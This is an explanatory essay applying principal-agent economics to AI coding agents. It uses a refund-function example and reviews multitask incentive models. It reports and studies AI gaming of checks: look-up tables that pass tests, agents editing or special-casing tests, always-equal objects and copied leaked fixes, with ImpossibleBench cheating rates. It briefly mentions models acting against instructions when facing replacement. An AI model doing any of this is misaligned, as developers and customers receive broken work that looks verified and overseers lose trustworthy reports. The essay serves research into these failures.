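# Hidden actions and metric gaming by AI agents when human review is limited: a principal-agent view

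## The terms of the problem when code is handed to an AI agent

In economics, the principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates work to another, the agent, and bears the result but cannot observe some of the agent's choices. Economists call these choices hidden actions and the problem they cause moral hazard. When the principal cannot tell good work from bad, it cannot reward good work or refuse bad work. The usual examples of principals and agents are patients and physicians, shareholders and managers, and insurers and the people they insure.

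Software teams now face the principal-agent problem with AI agents, which here are language models that edit files and run commands in a loop. The principal is the developer or company that asked for the work. The principal receives code, often more than anyone has time to read, along with some automatic scores and the agent's short summary of what it did.

### From request to merge

Suppose an online shop sometimes refunds customers more than they spent. A developer files an issue, a short note describing the fault, and assigns it to an agent. On the code-hosting site GitHub, assigning the issue to the Copilot agent is enough to start the job. GitHub says the agent opens a draft pull request (a proposed set of changes that people can inspect before it joins the main code), adds to it while working, and logs key steps. According to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, the agent has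 its own temporary machine, where it can explore the code, change it, and run tests and linters.

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an AI agent as a loop of processes rather than a single worker. A model proposes an action, a surrounding program called a harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next action. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* gives a typical order for fixing failing tests: run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit, and run the tests again. The user does not have to say which files to open or which commands to run, and one job can chain dozens of these steps.

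Automatic checks run during the work and usually again at the end. A test calls the code with a chosen input and compares the output with an expected one. Coverage is the share of the code's lines or branches that the tests execute. A linter scans the source for style faults and suspicious patterns without running it, and the lint score is the number it finds.

The developer then opens the pull request and finds the agent's summary, a green or red mark for each check, perhaps a coverage percentage, and the diff, which lists every line added or removed. A full record of the session may also be available. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes each message, tool use and result to a file on the user's machine. The marks take seconds to read, the diff takes longer, and the record can take longer still. If the developer approves the change, it merges into the main code and starts issuing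 refunds to customers.

### A function, three tests and a look-up table

The function at fault is `refund(total, already, request)`. Its inputs are what the customer paid, what the shop has already paid back, and what the customer now asks for. It should return the smaller of `request` and `total` minus `already`, and never less than 0. In the programming language Python that is one line of work:

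```python
def refund(total, already, request):
    return max(0, min(request, total - already))
```

The project has three tests, T1 to T3, and the agent can see all of them. Here is another function that passes them:

```python
def refund(total, already, request):
    if request == 30:
        return 30
    if request == 50:
        return 20
    return 0
```

This look-up version matches each request against those in the tests and returns the stored answer, without doing any arithmetic. Programmers call this special-casing. The code fails on inputs outside the tests.

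| Case | total | already | request | Intended result | Look-up version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 100 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| T2 | 100 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| T3 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| No test | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

In the last row, a customer who is owed 40 gets nothing. The same error can also make a refund too large. If a customer has already had 90 back on a purchase of 100 and asks for 30 more, the shop refunds the full 30, for a total of 120.

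Measuring test coverage does not help, because the three tests together execute every line of the look-up version, so coverage is 100 per cent. A linter can catch only that the function never uses `total` or `already`. Some linters report unused inputs by default, others only if someone has turned the rule on, and a pointless line mentioning both names would clear the warning. A person who reads the function sees the fault at once, but these few lines may arrive among several thousand others.

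### Where the economic idea came from

The term moral hazard comes from insurance. In *Uncertainty and Medical Care* (1963), the economist Kenneth Arrow explained that insurers worry about incentives because they want the insured event to be outside the policyholder's control, and it never completely is. For example, carelessness makes fires more likely, and the cost of an illness depends partly on the patient's choice of doctor and willingness to use medical services. Physicians act as a check for the insurer by certifying that treatment is necessary, but Arrow thought this check was far from perfect because nobody was checking the physicians themselves.

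Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, defines an agency relationship as one in which one party acts for another in some domain of decisions. The agent chooses an act, the payoff depends on the act and on chance, and the agent's fee depends on the payoff. Even a principal who understood the agent perfectly would have to monitor the act in order to replace the fee schedule with a direct order, and Ross noted that such monitoring may be feasible in principle but not economically viable. Similarly, when an AI agent submits a pull request, the principal can open the diff and the session record, but the agent's actions stay hidden in the economic sense as long as reading them costs more than the principal can spend.

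Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define agency costs as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on assurances of good conduct (bonding), and the residual loss, which is the harm that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those that would serve the principal best. For the shop, monitoring is the developer's reviewing time and the upkeep of the tests, and the residual loss is the wrong refunds that still get through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same accounting to AI agents and describes a trade-off in which wider rights to act reduce the principal's reviewing work but raise the residual loss, because more actions can go wrong.

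Arrow introduced the phrase "hidden action" in a later paper, *The Economics of Agency* (1984). He preferred it to "moral hazard", which properly applies to special cases in insurance. As Arrow summarised it, the economics literature had concentrated on situations where the principal cannot directly observe the action, and the action affects the outcome without completely determining it. If the action completely determined the outcome, the principal could work backwards from the outcome to the action. A patient's recovery, for example, may be due to a diligent physician or to good luck.

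Unlike in the medical case, luck plays little part in `refund`, which always gives the same output for the same input. The developer cannot tell which function the agent wrote because the three passed tests show only a small part of what it does, and at least two quite different functions would pass them. Repeating the tests adds nothing, whereas a long run of patients would gradually reveal a diligent physician. The developer needs different observations, such as from testing new inputs or reading the code.

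### Intent, proxy and audit

Intent is what the principal wants from the work, some of which always goes unwritten. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, note that anticipating every scenario in a task description would be impossibly costly, so an AI agent's instructions are usually incomplete. Arrow had made much the same point about contracts between people, who settle for simple ones because each added term costs something to state, understand and verify.

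A proxy is an observable measure used in place of intent, such as a test pass rate, a coverage figure or a lint score. It can diverge from intent even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Ferris and Bonilla followed a healthcare platform that an operator with no formal training in software engineering had built through coding agents. Several of its backup monitors checked that intermediate events had occurred, which did not establish that a usable backup existed. One of the platform's reports calculated its pass rate only from the checks that had returned a result, so a check that failed to run was left out of the total. This evidence comes from one operator's project, reconstructed from interviews and records, and does not show how common such faults are.

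Metric gaming means raising a proxy without fulfilling the intent it stands for. The look-up version is a clear case because it raises the pass rate to three out of three but leaves the shop with a broken refund page. When the proxy is a training reward or a benchmark score, researchers call this reward hacking.

An audit is a closer check of the agent's work than the routine metrics, and it takes more effort. For `refund`, it could mean reading the function line by line or running it on inputs the agent never saw. Either would expose the look-up version within a minute. Across a whole product, though, a team can audit only part of what its agents produce.

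### What the agent did, what it is like, and plain mistakes

A developer cannot tell from a wrong refund what kind of problem the shop has. Kaltenpoth and Müller (2025), in *Getting in Contract with Large Language Models*, sort the possible problems by when they arise. Hidden characteristics are facts the principal does not know about the agent before engaging it, namely what it can do and what it tends to do under pressure. Hidden actions occur during the work. Their example is a manager on a human software project who works mainly without supervision and has a schedule to meet, and who may prefer delivering poor software to delivering late.

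Hidden characteristics and hidden actions call for different responses. The principal can screen for hidden characteristics, for instance by comparing models on a benchmark before adopting one, but has to monitor the work or change the incentives to deal with hidden actions. A team that chose its model carefully may still receive a look-up table on a given task, and if it catches the table in review, it learns only a little about how often the model writes them.

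Arrow's own second category, hidden information, is broader than hidden characteristics because it covers anything the agent has observed and the principal has not. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) lists three sources of the extensive hidden information in language models. The agent works from a context window, the limited text it can take into account, which the principal has not read. Its behaviour depends on parameters that people can print out but struggle to interpret. The principal usually does not see the agent's reasoning, and any explanation the agent offers tends to be composed after the fact.

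Honest error needs keeping apart from all of this. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, points out that an agent whose incentives match the principal's exactly can still, through a gap in information, inadvertently do something the principal does not want. The refund function has room for such a slip:

```python
def refund(total, already, request):
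    return min(request, total - already)
```

This is a real attempt at the rule and passes T1, T2 and T3, but it omits the floor at zero. If a price correction lowers `total` to 50 after the shop has paid back 60, a request for 10 returns −10, which a payment system might treat as a charge.

A correct function, a careless one and a look-up version written to fit the tests all pass the same three tests, but adding more can distinguish them. A test for the case of −10 catches the careless version, and the natural repair, restoring the floor, works for every input. A test for (100, 0, 40) catches the look-up version, but an agent that is special-casing can pass it by adding a line just for requests of 40. The developer can tell the two apart without guessing at the agent's motives, by reading the code to see whether it calculates the result or returns set answers for particular inputs.

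### Two places where the proxy acts on the agent

Researchers disagree about whether AI agents have motives. In the economic models, the human agent dislikes effort, so the agent's choices depart from the principal's wishes. LaCroix holds that an AI system has no inherent values and that any conflict comes from an objective that people could not specify completely. Rauba and colleagues think it plausible that language models form goals of their own, and cite experiments in which models facing replacement acted against their instructions. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) finds a more ordinary conflict over payment, since paying by the amount of computation does little to encourage effort that the client cannot see. Gabison and Xian add that current agents do not meet all of the theory's criteria for an agent, including rationality.

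The look-up version requires only that a proxy influence what the agent produces, so it does not depend on how that dispute ends. A proxy can have this influence at two points.

One is training. In reinforcement learning, a training program gives the model a task, scores the attempt and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For coding tasks, a convenient score is whether the code passes tests. If T1, T2 and T3 were the whole score, the correct function and the look-up table would earn the same reward, and the adjustment would reinforce whichever one the model wrote. Over many tasks with too few tests, a model could develop a tendency to write code that handles only the tested cases, and the tendency could persist in jobs that are not scored. It would then be a hidden characteristic to the developer who later uses the model.

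The proxy also serves as the signal that the job is finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026) defines loops as agents repeating cycles of work until they meet a stop condition. In an ordinary session, the model judges when the task is complete. A user can instead write down a goal, which a second model checks each time the first tries to stop. If the goal has not been met, the second model sends the first back to work, until it meets the goal or runs out of permitted turns. Anthropic recommends criteria that leave no room for judgement, such as the number of tests passed, so that the agent cannot settle for "good enough" too early.

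That advice does prevent half-finished jobs. But if the goal is for T1, T2 and T3 to pass, the loop ends at the first version that passes them, whether that version is a look-up table or the correct function. Meeting this stop condition doesn't give the agent a reward or change its parameters. A company that buys its agent from a supplier can quickly change the stop condition by adding tests or asking for a different kind of evidence, but the supplier controls the training reward, and the company has to accept the resulting model.

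## Why effort moves to what is measured

The simplest principal–agent models give the agent only one task. Rauba and colleagues illustrate them with a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard the miner works. The miner shirks on a fixed wage. A large enough bonus for a good find solves the problem, because the miner has no other task to neglect. Most jobs involve several tasks, and a bonus for one can draw effort away from the rest. In the refund job, one task is passing T1, T2 and T3, and another is paying all the other customers the right amount.

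*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) extended the theory to such jobs. It begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to sacrifice curiosity, creative thinking and writing to drill the narrow skills in the exam. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, went further and gave her classes answers to questions on a statewide test to improve her own rating, which is comparable to writing the look-up version of `refund`.

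### Effort, signals and pay

In the model, the agent chooses an amount of effort for each of *n* tasks, written as a vector e = (e₁, …, eₙ). The effort costs the agent C(e) and is worth B(e) to the principal, who cannot observe it. What the principal observes is a set of signals x₁, x₂ and so on, each of which depends on the effort but also contains random noise. The wage is linear in the signals:

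wage = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + b

Each *a* is the pay rate for one signal, and *b* is a fixed sum. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed in 1987 that a linear rule is best if the agent works continuously over a period and can watch the results accumulate.

A risk-averse agent dislikes a wage that depends on luck, and the principal has to compensate for that. The principal therefore chooses the pay rates that maximise

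B(e) − C(e) − ½ρ × (variance of the wage),

where ρ is the agent's aversion to risk, knowing that the agent will respond with whatever effort suits the agent best. The fixed sum does not appear because it only moves money from one party to the other.

If the tasks do not affect each other's cost, the principal can set each pay rate separately, and should pay less for noisier signals. Tasks usually compete for the same hours, however. Suppose the principal can measure task 1 with some noise and cannot measure task 2 at all. The best pay rate for task 1 is then

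a₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + ρσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a little more effort on each task, σ₁² is the variance of the noise, and the C terms describe how the agent's costs rise. C₁₂ is positive when work on one task makes work on the other more costly. If there is no noise, each task is worth 1, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is 0.5, then the best rate is 0.5, half of what the measured work is worth. If the unmeasured task is worth 3 instead, the formula gives −0.5, a penalty for measured success. An agent who can lower the score at no cost would do so to avoid the penalty, so the principal's best option is to pay nothing for measured success.

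C₁₂ can also be negative, in which case a strong reward for the measured task helps the unmeasured one as well. The refund function may be like this. An agent that has worked out the general rule can pass all three tests with one line of code, so it gains little by storing answers. On a harder job, finding a general solution may take a long search while storing answers remains easy, and the two kinds of effort then compete. Under this model, test-based rewards are therefore a greater concern on hard jobs than on easy ones.

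Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate an extreme case of competition for attention with a home-remodelling contractor who divides attention between speed and care, and who will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. The customer can measure whether the job finishes on time but not how much care goes into it, and a job done without care is worthless. On a fixed wage, the contractor has no preference about how to divide the day and follows the customer's wishes. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, so the contractor spends every hour on speed. A fixed wage is therefore best, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. Effort shifts completely because the model treats the two kinds of attention as perfect substitutes. With weaker substitution, it would shift by degrees.

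### Weaker incentives, restrictions and divided jobs

One remedy, from the contractor example, is to reward the measurable task less. For a coding agent, the supplier could give the test pass rate a smaller share of the training reward, and the user could stop treating passing tests as enough to end a job. Both changes have drawbacks. Anthropic recommends measurable stop conditions because they prevent half-finished work, so a principal who weakens them loses some of that benefit. The remedy also relies on the contractor's willingness to do decent work unpaid, and a model that had learned only to raise its test score would have no such willingness.

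Another remedy is to restrict what the agent may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider an employer who finds it easier to ban an activity than to limit it, as with personal telephone calls at work. The employer should ban activities that attract too much of the employee's time, even if some are more valuable than others that remain allowed. The employer should also ban more activities when performance is harder to measure, which Holmstrom and Milgrom offer as an explanation for the rigid rules of bureaucracies.

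There is a good case for banning a coding agent from editing test files. Such edits are sometimes useful, since a test can be wrong, but they also let the agent make a failing test pass without fixing the code. The same applies to changing the settings that decide which checks run. A harness can enforce both bans through file permissions, which takes little reviewing time. Neither ban would prevent the look-up version of `refund`, because all of its special-casing is inside the function that the agent has to edit.

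The principal can also divide the work between agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom model two identical workers and a large number of small tasks, and find that each task should belong to only one worker. One worker should get the easily measured tasks and strong incentives, and the other should get the remaining tasks, with weaker incentives and a lighter workload. The strong incentives then do no harm, because the worker who receives them has no unmeasured task to neglect.

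In software, this is a reason to have different authors write the code and the tests. An agent that writes both can end up with tests that miss errors in its code. The careless version of `refund`, which omits the floor at zero, would pass any set of tests in which `total` never drops below `already`. A separate author, human or AI, would write the tests from the issue alone and earn no credit when the code passes. That author's work is hard to measure, so according to the theory it should not carry a strong reward.

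The work cannot be divided as cleanly as in the model. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that an employer cannot always separate quality from output, and here the same lines of code both pass the tests and pay the customers. An agent that can read the other author's tests can still store the expected answers in its code, so the team must keep some tests hidden from it. If both authors are copies of one model, they may also misread the issue in the same way.

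Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from ordinary firms. Fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their stores and franchised the rest. The two kinds of store were otherwise very similar, but franchisees kept at least 90 per cent of sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically had no explicit incentive pay. In their model, a strong reward for sales is safe for franchisees because they also own the store's long-term value and lose money if they run it down. The pattern fits this explanation but does not rule out others.

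Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, look for an AI counterpart to ownership. They suggest that designers base part of the reward on some of the wider results that a task contributes to. The shop could base the reward on complaints and reversed payments as well as tests. Those results arrive weeks later and depend on much more than one function, so they would be a noisy measure of whether the agent had written `refund` properly.

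### Distortion without noise

A performance measure can fail because it is noisy or because it responds to the wrong things. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that a contract based on something other than the principal's objective will generally fall short of the ideal, even when the agent is indifferent to risk. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) characterised performance measures by two properties, distortion and risk.

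In *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, Thiele (2007) models distortion as the angle between two arrows in a space with one axis per task. The coordinates of the value arrow are each task's contribution to the principal's result, and those of the score arrow are each task's contribution to the measured score. The agent divides effort in the proportions of the score arrow, whereas the principal wants the proportions of the value arrow. In this model, the principal's profit is proportional to the square of the cosine of the angle.

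If two tasks are equally valuable and the score responds to only one, the angle is 45 degrees and the principal earns half of what an undistorted score would bring. If the score responds to both but counts one twice as heavily as the other, the loss is 10 per cent. A score can also respond to work that has no value. Thiele repeats a report that AT&T rewarded its software engineers for the number of lines they wrote, and got programs that were longer than necessary.

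Changing the measure can move effort back to a neglected task, but other work then gets less. Thiele describes a business school at the University of Rochester that changed its evaluation and rewards in the early 1990s to improve teaching. Teaching improved significantly and research output fell. As in the model, the staff had limited time, and the school had shifted some of it from research to teaching.

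The three refund tests have almost no risk in Baker's sense, so their whole weakness is distortion. Adding more tests of inputs that the agent can see and store would not change the distortion, but a different kind of measure could reduce it. This benefit is separate from Holmström's 1979 result that any signal with new information about effort has some value.

### Wang and Huang's version for AI

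Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, rebuild the multitask model without a wage. The quality of the work has N dimensions, and the evaluation covers K of them, where K is less than N. The agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among all N, and more effort on a dimension improves it at a diminishing rate. The principal gives each dimension a true weight *w*, and the evaluation gives each measured dimension a reward weight *r*. The agent behaves as if its weights were

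- λr + (1−λ)w on measured dimensions
- (1−λ)w on unmeasured ones

λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation drives behaviour in place of what the principal values. Wang and Huang assume only that a language model's behaviour fits this pattern, not that the model carries out this calculation. They propose estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

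Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort to divide between two dimensions, one measured and one not. The output on each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and every *w* and *r* is 1. An equal split is ideal, with a total value of 2 × √50, or 14.1. With λ at 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 on the measured dimension and 0.5 on the unmeasured one. The agent shifts effort until another unit would bring the same weighted gain on either dimension. For square roots, this means dividing the budget in proportion to the squares of the weights, which are 1 and 0.25, so the measured dimension gets 80 units and the unmeasured one gets 20.

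| λ | Effort, measured / unmeasured | Measured score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ideal) | 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 / 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | about 99 / 1 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

From the top row to the bottom, the measured score rises by about 40 per cent while the value of the work falls by 23 per cent, and a principal who looks only at the score does not see the fall.

Wang and Huang's main proposition, that unmeasured dimensions get too little effort, holds up, but one of their corollaries does not. According to that corollary, a measured dimension also gets too little effort whenever its reward weight *r* is below its true weight *w*. If *r* drops to 0.8 in the example and λ stays at 0.5, the agent's weights become 0.9 and 0.5, and their squares are 0.81 and 0.25. The measured dimension then gets about 76 units of effort, well above the ideal 50, even though *r* is below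 *w*.

The mistake is in the threshold. Wang and Huang divide the agent's weight on a dimension by the true weight and compare the result with 1. The right comparison uses the budget multiplier, which is the gain from one more unit of total effort. At the ideal split, the true weight times the marginal output equals the ideal multiplier on every dimension. At the agent's split, the agent's weight times the marginal output equals the agent's multiplier. Marginal output falls as effort rises, so a dimension gets more than its ideal effort exactly when

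(agent's weight / true weight) > (agent's multiplier / ideal multiplier).

In the example, the multipliers are 0.0515 and 0.0707, a ratio of 0.73. The measured dimension (0.9) is above this ratio, and the unmeasured one (0.5) is below it.

The companion claim, that a measured dimension gets too much effort whenever *r* exceeds *w*, is also false. With three dimensions of true weight 1, reward weights of 3 and 1.1 on two of them, and λ = 0.5, the dimension with *r* = 1.1 gets about 21 units instead of the ideal 33, because the dimension with *r* = 3 gets 75. Wang and Huang offer the index as a way to find weak points before deployment, but a team that had lowered the weight on its tests might conclude from it that the agent was neglecting them when it was still giving them too much effort.

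Lowering that weight helps, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on weaker incentives would suggest. At *r* = 0.2, the split is 59 to 41 and the total value is 14.08, just short of the ideal 14.14. However, the model overstates the benefit because its agent always spends the whole budget, whereas in the 1991 model a weak reward can lead the agent to work less.

Wang and Huang also argue that evaluation covers a vanishing share of quality as an agent gains tools. They assume that the number of quality dimensions grows with the square of the number of tools, because a fixed fraction of tool pairs interact and each such pair adds a dimension. They also assume that each dimension has a minimum cost to evaluate, and that the evaluation budget grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Coverage must then tend to zero, but it may become small only when the agent has very many tools.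 If a tenth of pairs interact and the team can check five dimensions per tool, it can cover everything at 10 tools, 84 per cent at 100 and 10 per cent at 1,000.

Falling coverage does not by itself mean greater harm, although Wang and Huang say that it does. If the evaluation measured nothing, every weight would shrink by the same factor and the agent would choose the ideal split. With one measured dimension, λ at 0.5 and all other weights at 1, increasing the total number of dimensions from 2 to 100 reduces the loss from 5 per cent of the ideal value to 0.5 per cent, because a single reward of ordinary size then competes with 99 other dimensions for the agent's effort. The loss becomes severe if the reward on the measured dimension grows with the size of the job. With *r* at 100, the agent puts 99 of its 100 units of effort into that dimension, and four fifths of the value is lost. A test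 score that stands in for an entire product resembles this second case.

Baker's geometry suggests that a single overall judgement of the finished work could escape the counting problem, since a single score causes no distortion if it responds to every task in proportion to that task's value. Such a score is difficult to build. Wang and Huang argue that a single score is only one dimension of feedback, however complex the evaluator, but the number of figures in the report matters less than what they respond to.

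Wang and Huang present theoretical results. They propose an experiment that would give the same model more tools and check whether the unmeasured parts of its work get worse, but they leave it to future research.

### An agent with no wage

Economists built these models for people, who want money, dislike some kinds of effort and have aims of their own. An AI agent receives no wage, someone else pays for its computation, and its designer chose its objective. On this view, an incentive scheme has no conflict of interest to resolve, and a look-up table is just a product defect.

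Part of the economic theory depends on features that language models may lack. The risk aversion in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, for example, has no obvious counterpart in a language model. But effort can shift towards measured tasks without risk aversion, as Baker's risk-neutral agent shows. The agent need not dislike work either, since the remodelling contractor is happy to work up to a point. The shift requires limited effort, a measure that omits something valuable, and behaviour that responds to the measure. Training on test results can produce that response without a wage.

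Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that a designer and an AI agent seem to share a goal, but the agent's reward function contains only the goal the designer managed to state. In one boat-racing video game, OpenAI rewarded a learning system for points, and the system circled a group of targets without finishing the race. When the stated reward differs from the true goal, the designer and the agent each benefit from actions that can leave the other worse off. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call such an agent weakly strategic, to distinguish it from one that would manipulate people or rewrite its own reward.

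They explain the gap with the theory of incomplete contracts. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. People can almost never write one, partly because of the costs Arrow described, and reward designers face similar problems. In the refund job, nobody thought of a price correction after a refund, listing every such case would take longer than writing the function, and no automatic check can confirm the code is sensible.

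Contracts between people work despite their gaps because law and custom supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human worker, both rewarded only for moving boxes across a room. When a vase appears in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the worker walks around it, knowing that breaking it would bring a bill, a bad reputation or at least embarrassment. A programmer whose contract mentioned only T1, T2 and T3 would likewise know that the shop was not paying for a table of three answers.

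Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply the same idea to language models. They treat an action and its reward as a contract, and suggest that the model implicitly accepts or rejects it. This is hard to take literally, because a model in training cannot decline. They also point out that the user sees the output but not the process that produced it, which is a closer parallel. They want models to learn the social norms that fill the gaps in human agreements. In Wang and Huang's terms, a model that learned these norms would have a lower λ and would give more weight to what nobody measured.

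Rauba and colleagues defend the economic approach against three objections. One is that even people don't maximise utility consistently, so there is little reason to expect a language model to. They reply that training optimises an explicit objective, which makes the assumption more natural for AI than for people. This describes training fairly, but a model at work in a shop may have only habits from training rather than an objective. Wang and Huang's assumption that the agent behaves as if it had certain weights is easier to defend.

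Rauba and colleagues also answer the objection that better technology will let supervisors see everything an agent does. They argue that a model's internal computation would still be hard to interpret, and that there would be little reason to delegate if monitoring cost nothing. The argument about cost is the stronger one for the shop.

Rauba and colleagues argue that a principal can still limit the possible outcomes and design incentives, despite the remaining objection that economists' remedies will not work on machines. Limits are easy to apply to AI agents, for example by banning them from editing tests. Incentives are harder to apply, because a company that uses a finished model cannot offer it a bonus. Rauba and colleagues concede that a contract with an AI is ill-defined, and suggest that the nearest equivalent is the model's public release.

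The company that sells the AI service, however, has both income and costs. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, the supplier secretly chooses between a cheap model and a better one, and decides how much computation to use. The client pays the supplier a share of the output's value. Below a minimum share the supplier uses no computation, and in some cases it switches to the better model when the share reaches a higher threshold. If only one model is available, the client's best offer is the square root of the minimum share, so a minimum of 0.04 gives an offer of 0.2. The scheme assumes that the client can measure quality, which is possible on the benchmark questions used to calibrate the scheme. A shop that paid its supplier by the pass rate on T1 to T3 would recreate the multitask problem with real payments.

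Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has described a future in which AI systems game whatever standard people apply and people eventually lose control. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that this does not fit what economists know about agency failures. But economists' models rarely include an agent more capable than its principal, and they usually assume that someone can enforce the contract. They also mostly cover what an agent can extract from the delegated job, not what it might do with those gains afterwards.

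These omissions matter less for a coding agent whose principal can refuse to merge its work. A more relevant weakness is that small changes in the models' assumptions can reverse their advice. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the argument for weakening a reward becomes an argument for strengthening it when C₁₂ changes sign, and nobody can tell from theory alone which sign applies to a given programming job.

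## How tests and lint scores are met without the intended result

The multitask models predict that agents will neglect unmeasured work, especially when an honest solution is hard to find. Four experiments published between October 2025 and November 2026 provide evidence about this prediction for coding agents. The agents achieved good test scores, or tried to, in ways that went beyond the look-up approach in the `refund` example. An agent can change the code, the tests, the source of its answer, or where in the product the tested behaviour is located.

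| What the agent changes | In the refund job | What the shop receives |
|---|---|---|
| The code | It writes the look-up version | A function that works for T1 to T3 only |
| The tests | It rewrites T2 to expect whatever the faulty function returns | The old fault, with a green mark beside it |
| The source of the answer | It finds a finished `refund` somewhere and copies it | Possibly a correct function |
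| The deliverable | It puts the calculation into the web page that the tests open, and leaves `refund` broken | A page that works and a function that does not |

The simplest way for an agent to special-case a test is to store the expected answers. It can also return an object that counts as equal to whatever the test compares it with, or give different answers depending on how many times the test has called the function. Another method is to change the tests themselves, for example by deleting them or altering the settings that decide which ones run.

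Copying a finished answer differs from other ways of gaming tests because the code may be correct. A shop that only wants correct refunds loses little if the agent copies a good function and the licence allows it. Copying harms whoever uses the score to judge or train the model, because the score then measures searching instead of programming.

Code that looks like special-casing can also appear when there are no tests to satisfy. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 jobs in a fictional company's business software. One policy was to order only from American vendors. Each vendor's record had a country field, but the agent's code looked for words such as "American" or "Northern" in the vendor's name. The software raised an error when code crashed, but not when an order broke the policy. Ivanov and colleagues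 see this as a form of gaming, in which code that runs is the proxy for completing the job correctly. It could equally be a bad shortcut by an agent that had not looked at the records carefully.

### Tests that no honest solution can pass

One way to distinguish gaming from bad programming is to set tasks that good programming cannot complete. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this by using a language model to rewrite tests so that they contradicted the written task. The tests came from two established benchmarks, LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (repairs to real open-source projects). In a "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong value, as if T2 required 21 instead of 20. A "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, as if T2 required both 20 and 21.

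The instructions told the agents to put the written task first, so any pass on the altered tests was a violation. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran the altered tests against the original human repair and an empty patch, and discarded any that either one passed. This removed 8.8 per cent of the one-off versions and 3.4 per cent of the conflicting ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they did not check its altered tests this way.

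The agents could read and edit the tests, though they were told not to edit them, and they had up to ten submissions with feedback on failures. GPT-5 passed 76 per cent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. On the conflicting tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50 per cent and OpenAI's o3 passed 49 per cent. Cheating was much rarer on the short problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9 per cent of the one-off versions. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are out of date, but the comparisons between conditions stay useful for longer.

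The models cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each in more than 14 per cent of their passes: editing tests, special-casing, creating objects that equal anything, and returning answers that change from call to call. Making the tests read-only therefore helped most with models like Opus 4.1 but did not block the other methods.

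Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to near zero, which is unsurprising because an agent is unlikely to match a wrong answer it cannot see. Hiding them also lowered the agents' scores on the ordinary, unaltered tasks, so a team that hides all its tests loses some honest solutions.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often agents cheated on the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems. The loosest prompt told them to follow the description and pass all the tests, and GPT-5 cheated 92 per cent of the time. The strictest told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to tailor the code to it. Under that prompt, GPT-5's rate fell to 1 per cent, and o3's fell from over 85 per cent to 33 per cent. Both models still cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under a second prompt that left out the demand to pass the tests, so high rates did not depend on that demand. With the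 demand included, the loosest prompt asks for two incompatible things, and an agent that passes the tests has arguably obeyed half of it.

A stricter prompt reduced cheating less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, lowering GPT-5's rate from 66 to 54 per cent and Opus 4.1's from 55 to 50. Zhong and colleagues got a larger reduction in the OpenAI models by letting agents end the run by asking for a human. GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12, though Opus 4.1's changed much less. Much of the OpenAI models' cheating therefore depended on a loop that kept prompting them for another submission. In ordinary use, a stop condition that accepts only passing tests has the same effect.

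These percentages measure how often agents cheat when a test is wrong and honest work cannot succeed. Most tests are not wrong, so the percentages don't show how often an agent would cheat in everyday jobs. In the terms of the multitask model, the experiment makes success impossible through any amount of honest effort, while the shortcuts take little effort.

### Looking for a finished answer

Training tasks for coding agents often come from the history of a public project. The task builder takes a copy of the code from just before someone fixed a bug, gives the agent a description of the bug, and scores the result with the tests that came with the fix. If the builder is careless, the copy still contains the later history, including the fix. An agent that finds and copies the fix passes the tests and earns the reward.

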